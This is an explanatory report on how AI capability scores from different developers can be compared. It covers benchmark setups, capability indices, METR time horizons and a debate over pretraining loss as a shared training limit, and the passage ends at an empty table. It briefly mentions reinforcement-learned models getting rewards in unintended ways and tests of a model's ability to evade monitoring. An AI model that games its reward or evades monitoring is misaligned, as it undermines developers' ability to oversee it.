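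Anthropic reported a score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than three standard errors above the 55% that Epoch AI measured. Epoch used the API's default temperature, left the system prompt empty, and asked the model to reason step by step without worked examples. Older models are more sensitive to prompts, which might explain the gap, though Mistral Large 2407, released the same year, shows no such discrepancy.

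Published agentic scores also appear less inflated than the scaffold experiments might suggest. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compared published scores for 66 pairs of model and benchmark with new results from a single scaffold, adapted slightly for each family of models. The published score was within the new result's 95% confidence interval in 44 pairs, below it in 17, and above it in 5. Four of those five were on SWE-bench Pro, where models can copy solutions from the version history.

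Outsiders can usually reach the scores that developers claim. But a third of the published scores fell outside the interval, when chance alone would put only a few there. In the 17 pairs where the model did better in the new scaffold, the published score understated what the model could do, and a comparison based on that score would have been unfair.

### Where the informal system works

Developers' scores are comparable enough for most purposes on tests with fixed questions and short answers that a program can check, if the gap between the scores is larger than the sampling error. GPQA Diamond was such a test in 2025. It no longer helps much in ranking the leading models because they now get nearly all of its 198 questions right, and stricter rules for running the test wouldn't change that. For open-weight models, a reader also needs to know which company hosted the model.

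Scores from different developers on agentic tests can be compared only roughly. A lead of 20 points will usually remain after a change of scaffold, although GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro and Qwen on *Harness-Bench* show that it may not. A lead of less than 5 points may disappear on a second run, even without a change of scaffold. Between 5 and 20 points, whether the lead holds depends on the scaffold, and readers can't correct for this if they don't know which one each developer used.

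Some agentic tests are more sensitive to setup than others. Discarding M2's earlier reasoning lowered its score by 23 points on Tau² but by only 2 on SWE-bench Verified, and extra memory raised scores by as much as 6 points on Terminal-Bench but by less than 2 on SWE-bench. Informal conventions are therefore least reliable for long tasks with many tools, where a small difference in setup has more chances to change what the model does next.

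## Can scores from different benchmarks be put on one scale?

Launch tables overlap so little that two models may have no benchmark in common. Since 2025, several organisations have tried to solve this by statistically combining scores from many benchmarks into a capability index. The index gives each model a single number, so readers can compare two models even if nobody has tested both on the same benchmark. This handles missing scores well but does much less to correct for differences in how developers ran the tests.

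### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they solve some of its tasks and fail others. Two poor models may both score close to 0% even though one is much better, and two excellent models may both score close to 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models reach the top of its range, and GPQA Diamond is close to that point. Lucky guesses and errors in the answer key often make the usable range narrower than 0 to 100%.

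Saturation also makes it hard to compare models from different years. GPT-2, from 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models from 2025 would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test from 2019, so neither test covers the full range of ability between GPT-2 and these newer models.

### How overlapping scores build a scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

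expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises around that point. Saturation corresponds to the flat ends of the curve. On a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a model that improves from C = 0 to C = 1 goes from 50% to 73%, but one that improves from C = 4 to C = 5 goes only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

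Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so the researchers estimated them by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because the scale depends on models tested on several benchmarks.

In a made-up example, two tests both have a slope of 1. Model A took only the first and model B took only the second, but an older model took both.

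| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 27% | 0 |
| Model A | 73% | – | 1.0 |
| Model B | – | 62% | 1.5 |

If test 1 has a difficulty of 0, the older model's capability is also 0, because it scored 50% on that test. Its 27% on test 2 puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so test 2 has a difficulty of 1. Model A's 73% puts it one unit above test 1, at 1.0. Model B's 62% puts it half a unit above test 2, at 1.5, so B is more capable than A despite its lower percentage.

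The choice of 0 for test 1 was arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

Suppose A's developer had used a more generous setup, with better tools or a larger budget, and A had scored 81% instead of 73%. A's estimated capability would rise to about 1.45, and B's lead would almost disappear. The formula has no term for the setup, so it counts the extra eight points as ability.

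The older model's setup also affects B's estimated capability. If a better scaffold had raised the older model's score on test 2 from 27% to 35%, test 2 would seem easier, with a difficulty of about 0.6, and B's capability would fall to 1.1. An error in a linking score therefore affects every model whose position depends on that link. Real indices have many links, so each one matters less.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

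Epoch AI applies this method to a regularly updated set of scores and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each AI model instead of a single best one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published figure is the average of that range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

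Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

The slopes of real tests vary a good deal. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is better for ranking models with an ECI near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

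When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it took first place on the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is only about seven weeks of progress. It is also smaller than the 90% intervals for several earlier leading models, which were 3 to 7 points wide. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval ran from 142.6 to 147.3 and o3's from 145.3 to 148.5, so the data didn't clearly separate them.

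### How far setup differences get into the index

The scores behind the ECI come from Epoch's own runs, independent rankings and developers' reports. Epoch's runs use consistent setups, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the outside scores generally don't come from the same scaffold for different models. When a model had several scores from different settings, they took the highest. That choice favours models tested in more ways, much as Chatbot Arena favoured companies with many entries.

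Judging by the slopes, a better setup that raises a score from 73% to 81% is worth roughly 6 ECI points on a test with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's and roughly 2 on one with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's. If the setup affects only one of ten equally informative tests, the model's index rises by about a tenth of that, too little to notice. If a developer got similar improvements on every test, its model's index would rise by the full 2 to 6 points, at least as much as Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

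Combining many scores therefore reduces the effect of chance errors in single runs but does little to correct for a consistent advantage. The published intervals don't account for such an advantage either. Epoch's fit allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, but it assumes that the noise doesn't favour any particular model.

Epoch AI has reduced the problem in other ways. Ho and colleagues left out results from the many specialised scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, because a model tuned for one test would get an unrepresentative capability score. Epoch also accepts that developers may report only flattering results, so it uses its own runs and independent rankings, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. The index is more trustworthy than a set of launch tables, mainly because so much of its data comes from other sources.

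### Anthropic's index and METR's

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, notes that the AECI combines internal and external benchmarks on one scale. Outsiders can't recalculate a score that depends on internal tests, and AECI values aren't directly comparable with public ECI values.

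Anthropic uses the index to track its own progress. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead at that rate. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error.

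Whether Mythos Preview marked a change of pace depends on which model is taken as the start of the new trend. Anthropic estimated that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the trend started with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it started with Opus 4.6. The second estimate covers only two months, so it depends largely on a single unusual model.

In November 2026, METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also estimated more broadly that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence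 METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Chance can also produce an apparent acceleration. Ho and colleagues applied a rule for detecting speed-ups to simulated histories of steady progress, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of them on average. A bend in an index is therefore weak evidence of acceleration by itself, though METR had other evidence and may have used a better procedure.

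METR also has an index, the MCI, and describes the modelling behind it in an appendix to its November review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). There is no fixed conversion between points on these three indices.

### Human time as a rival scale

An ECI of 160 is only meaningful in comparison with other models' scores. METR is better known for a scale with a familiar unit, the time a task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon isn't how long the model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

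METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for each model. This is the same logistic curve as in the ECI, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long humans take instead of other models' scores. If a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, with time in minutes, then p is 50% when log₂(t) = 6, so the 50% time horizon is 64 minutes. The same model's 80% time horizon is 13 minutes.

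For comparisons between developers, this scale has a big advantage over launch tables because METR runs every model itself. It uses one set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults, then measures the model on a separate set, as good elicitation requires. The scaffolds still differ between models, but a single organisation chooses them, and it has no model to sell. The disadvantage is that the scale doesn't cover every model. A measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's list of unmeasured models included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

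The original tasks also became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or over three and a half doublings. The length of task leading models could complete had been doubling about every four months, so the interval covers more than a year of progress. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, just below the interval's lower end. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, and for many of those the time a human would need is a guess. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

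METR published a revised set of tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. The time-horizon trend continued on the longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

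The results on judgment were weaker. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Longer tasks restore some room at the top of the scale, but METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them, which reduces the benefit of basing the scale on measured human times.

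### Are the steps on these scales equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Temperature works similarly, in that warming a given quantity of water from 10 to 20 degrees takes the same amount of heat as warming it from 20 to 30. Critics reply that the ECI's equal steps come from the choice of curve.

If three models score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same test, the logistic curve puts the second model 2.20 units above the first and the third 2.40 units above the second, so the second gap is larger. Statisticians sometimes use a different S-curve, based on the normal distribution, which gives gaps of 1.28 and 1.04 units, so the second gap is smaller. The two curves look almost the same on a chart, and benchmark scores are too noisy to show which is right. Both curves rank the three models in the same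 order.

Time horizons have a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

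The two scales also give different impressions of the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly:

exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is about two-thirds higher. The formula converts these scores to time horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours, not far from the measured values of about 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is thus more than 30 times as long as GPT-4's. Progress appears as a straight line on the capability chart and as a sharply accelerating curve on the time chart. Neither can be treated as the true shape of progress, because nobody has an independent measure of capability to check them against.

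This objection matters little for comparisons between developers, which mostly need the right order, but it matters much more for claims about speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's figure of 1.9 is just below that, and stretching the top of the scale slightly would put it above 2.

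### One number for uneven abilities

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index, but its 164 on software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. So which model comes out as more capable overall depends on how many mathematics and software tests Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting a benchmark in half would nearly double its weight, because their method treats each benchmark as one item.

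Models from different developers also have consistent strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Burnham (2025), cited by Ho and colleagues, found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

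Epoch AI's main defence is that different benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. It compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The figure for different categories would be much lower if ability in mathematics had little to do with ability in coding.

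Epoch acknowledges that this evidence is weak. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, and many of the models come from different years. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on nearly any test, which raises the correlation without showing that the tests similarly rank competing models released in the same month, as launch tables do. The correlation of 0.73 is good evidence for using the index to track progress over several years, but much weaker evidence for using it to choose between Astra and Fable 5.1.

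The index also agrees fairly well with METR's results, which come from different tasks. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. Combining tests clearly removes some noise, though here too the models span several years.

### Tests that follow the models

People build benchmarks with current models in mind, avoiding tests that every model passes or that no model will pass for years, because neither kind is useful. Some builders also discard questions that particular models already answer correctly, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage against other models. Epoch then selects benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated.

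The index estimates each test's difficulty, which lets it correct for harder tests, and each test's slope, which lets it correct for tests that cover a narrower range of ability. Both corrections rely on every test following the same S-shaped curve. They also work poorly for the newest tests, where few models have high scores. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those tests are.

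A change in what people choose to test is harder to correct for. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that progress in time horizons sped up by 40% that October, and regards the two findings as consistent. But the findings are not fully independent, because both scales consist largely of problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and developers began to train models heavily on such problems around that time. Both scales could therefore overstate how much models have improved at other work, even though they agree.

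Tests of ordinary work suggest that the bias is real. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

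The ranking would still be right if every model fell short by the same amount, but Epoch has some evidence that they don't. It suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index understates the gap between these models and closed ones.

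## Would pretraining loss be a better common measure?

The indices and time horizons depend on people choosing tasks and running models on them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure that involves no tasks. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

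Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Later stages, including reinforcement learning (RL), turn the base model into a product. In RL, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Pretraining loss is a property of the base model.

### The proposal

A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it can give short codes to the tokens it expects. Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to compress a huge amount of data, so progress in compression should track general intelligence, whoever or whatever did the research.

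Pachocki also wants to use the measure for safety. He proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until they reach a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour (quoted in David Manheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

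### How loss is calculated

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

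perplexity = e^L

L is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.10, "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, the loss, is about 2.0, which gives a perplexity of about 7.4. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely words.

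OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is 37% at a loss of 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

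Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. The loss scale ranks models and measures the gaps between them, but nobody can know what a model with a loss of 0.69 can do until somebody has trained one and tried it.

### What loss leaves out of the test

Loss depends on very few of the setup choices that affect a benchmark score. The tester reads the model's probabilities directly, so nobody has to write instructions, pick a temperature, supply tools or extract an answer from a reply. Running the same text again gives almost exactly the same loss. A developer's elicitation effort doesn't matter either because, as OpenAI notes, chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

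Loss also avoids some faults in the tests. It has no answer key that could contain errors, as the one for Humanity's Last Exam did. Each token gets a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, so the same text can separate GPT-3.5 from models released four years later. No text is perfectly predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, but OpenAI's latest models are still improving. Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

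A model with lower loss can still get fewer answers right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this mathematically for perplexity, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.51 every time. Its top prediction is always right, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 in eight cases out of ten and 0.30 in the other two, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. It is right only 80% of the time, but its loss is 0.28.

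### Tokens of different lengths

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Manheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If one model reads "chocolate" as a single token and another reads it as "choc" and "olate", the second model makes an extra prediction that is nearly certain to be right. This lowers its average loss without making it any better at predicting the text.

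The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of bytes in the text (a byte is roughly one character of English or code):

loss per byte = loss per token / average bytes per token

Here are two invented models reading the same file of 12,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
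| Total loss over the file | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Loss per byte | 0.250 | 0.267 |

Model B's loss per token is 20% lower, but model A predicts the file better. A loss limit of 0.85 per token would stop B's developer and let A's continue, although A is the stronger model. According to Manheim, an uncorrected limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's.

Several OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the correction was easy. Both points are fair, and the phrase "other measurements" allows for the correction. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) treats the dependence on tokens as a practical obstacle to any threshold, but dividing by bytes solves most of that problem. O'Shei's other objection, that the loss also depends on which text the tester uses, is harder to answer.

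Some text is much easier to predict than other text. The same model might have a loss of 0.25 per byte on code full of repeated patterns and 0.35 on unusual research code. If one company reported the first figure and another reported 0.30 on its own files, nobody could tell which had the better model. Each company's models may also have an advantage on its own code, because training could have included other files with the same style and function names. Even if OpenAI published more precise figures and converted them to loss per byte, other companies would need to test their models on the same text, which comes from OpenAI's private codebase.

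### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an "excellent research tool", useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, and says that labs rarely share such data. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, sets them out and reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies' curves can be compared only by slope, not by level, because each company measured its models on its own code.

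Even the slopes depend on how a company divides text into tokens. An improvement of 0.03 per byte appears as 0.12 per token if tokens average four bytes, but as 0.09 if they average three. This conversion factor cancels out in a ratio between two slopes from one company, as long as the company doesn't change how it divides text. The ratio still depends on the text being measured, since a better model may improve more on some kinds of code than on others.

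Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures from Kaplan's reply, which use Anthropic's internal capability index (AECI), alongside Epoch AI's public index.

| Model | Loss per token on OpenAI's code | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
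| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. The difference is that OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

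The public index gives almost the same scores as the AECI, and a consistently better setup would probably add only 2 to 6 points, so setup alone can't plausibly explain gaps of this size.

OpenAI's later models are an even stronger example. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have treated them as roughly the same model, although GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 scores 153.

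### What would happen under a limit

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can change the measured loss through their training mix or the format of the evaluation. Under a limit on loss, a company that wants to keep training has an incentive to make its model look worse at prediction, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that companies will inflate their scores. Raschka notes that choosing how much code to include in the training data is a normal part of pretraining. A company could reduce that share slightly, get a higher loss on the code used for the test, and recover the lost coding ability later with reinforcement learning.

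In the comments on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities that matter. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks loss is otherwise harder to game than most alternatives. Both can be right, because a developer can easily make a base model predict one kind of text worse, but can't easily make it predict varied, unseen text better without making it more capable. Launch tables are unreliable because developers can raise benchmark scores without a matching gain in capability, and loss is harder to game in that way. Loss is therefore more trustworthy for describing progress than for enforcing a limit against a developer that wants to evade it.

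The third drawback is that a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier than pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Lorica, discussing the reply, points out that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

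These objections apply fully to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also included "other measurements". Those could include tests of finished models, though the passage doesn't name any.

Kaplan would use several measures together, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. Kaplan's measures are much closer than loss to what people need to know when making a safety decision. But they also have the problems that loss avoids, since an overall capability score depends on benchmarks, and the result of an evasion test depends on the scaffold, the instructions and how hard the tester tried. Neither company has yet offered a measure that is both complete and easy to compare.

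### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data in OpenAI's chart and finds a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's wider range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

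The difference between these rates matters for Pachocki's proposal because going from a loss of 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window would take about five or six months at the recent rate and around three years at the earlier one.

During the slow period, the loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved until GPT-5.3, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs. gw calls this the explanation to beat, without claiming it is certainly true, and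 criticises METR for leaving it out.

Anthropic's curve gives gw's explanation some support. Techkoll reports that METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's reply and found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to be falling faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. If AI assistance had suddenly made pretraining research several times as productive everywhere, Anthropic's curve would probably bend more sharply too, whereas catching up after a stall would produce a sharp bend only at the company that had stalled. The comparison is rough because the two companies measured different code, but it counts against treating the sevenfold figure as the whole industry's new pace.

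### Why the indices show no matching bend

Benchmark results don't show the sevenfold acceleration that they should if lower loss means a more intelligent model. OpenAI's best score on the ECI rose from 155 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the trend of 14 that began in 2024. METR's own index, the MCI, shows no break at that point either.

METR published a possible explanation in a note on 5 December. According to Techkoll, contributors Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich think that models differ in how well they use many output tokens as well as in how well they predict each one. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can solve harder problems even if its base model has barely improved. The ECI and MCI let models write at length, so their scores reflect both abilities, while loss measures only how well a model predicts.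 METR describes such notes as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports.

This explains the flat part of OpenAI's curve well, since capability scores rose quickly from o1 to GPT-5.2 while loss stayed almost level. It explains 2026 less completely, because the indices kept rising at the same rate while prediction improved much faster. Either gains from the use of output tokens must have slowed at about the same time, or a given fall in loss must now add less to benchmark scores. The note's hypothesis allows the balance between the two abilities to change, but the available data can't show why the changes would cancel out so closely.

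The dates of earlier bends fit the view that reinforcement learning has mattered more for the indices. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) observes that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Neither date matches the bend in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores among models that don't reason before answering have risen by only 6 points a year.

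The bend could also be partly a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artefact, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but accepts that it's possible. Every model was tested on the same text, so chance in the choice of text affects them all and partly cancels out, as in a paired benchmark comparison. In a small sample, however, a few files that happen to resemble the newer models' training data could noticeably lower those models' average loss.

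A change of tokens is another possible cause. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens and a higher loss per token. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.878 on GPT-4's tokens. The improvement from GPT-4 would then be about 0.03 instead of 0.006, so progress in the slow period would look faster. A correction of this size would reduce the sevenfold ratio but not remove the steep fall in 2026.

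### One text for every company

An outside organisation could settle several of these questions by running every company's base models on the same text. The text would have to be recent, secret and absent from every model's training data. The organisation would also have to give every model the same format and amount of preceding text, because both affect the loss. It could then divide each model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text.

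This would make the levels comparable as well as the slopes. If OpenAI's models showed the same bend on code from elsewhere, most of the reason for Ord's worry would be gone. If the bend disappeared, the sevenfold figure would reflect OpenAI's test files more than its models. Using several kinds of text, such as code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, would show whether one company's lead came from training on more of one kind of material. As models trained on newer data, the organisation would have to replace the texts and run some older models on the new ones so that old and new results could be compared.

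A shared text wouldn't help with reinforcement learning, and keeping it secret would only partly prevent gaming. A company that didn't know the exact files couldn't tune its model to them, but it could still train on less code to stay above a limit. Such a test would work best for comparing base models and checking claims about the pace of pretraining, with separate tests for the finished models.

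The main practical obstacle is that companies rarely let outsiders use the base models behind their leading products. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment to avoid helping competitors. One loss figure per model would reveal much less than the redacted evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both now published loss curves. Pachocki still sees a real drawback to publishing them, since they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and figures on a common scale would make that picture clearer still.

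## Which safety decisions depend on comparing models across developers?

Several safety decisions depend on comparing models from different companies. A shared limit on training would be one. Developers already make others under their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or its developer must stop.

The table lists three decisions that depend on how a company rates other developers' models, with the harm that follows if it rates them too high or too low.

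| Decision | Harm if the company overrates the other models | Harm if it underrates them |
|---|---|---|
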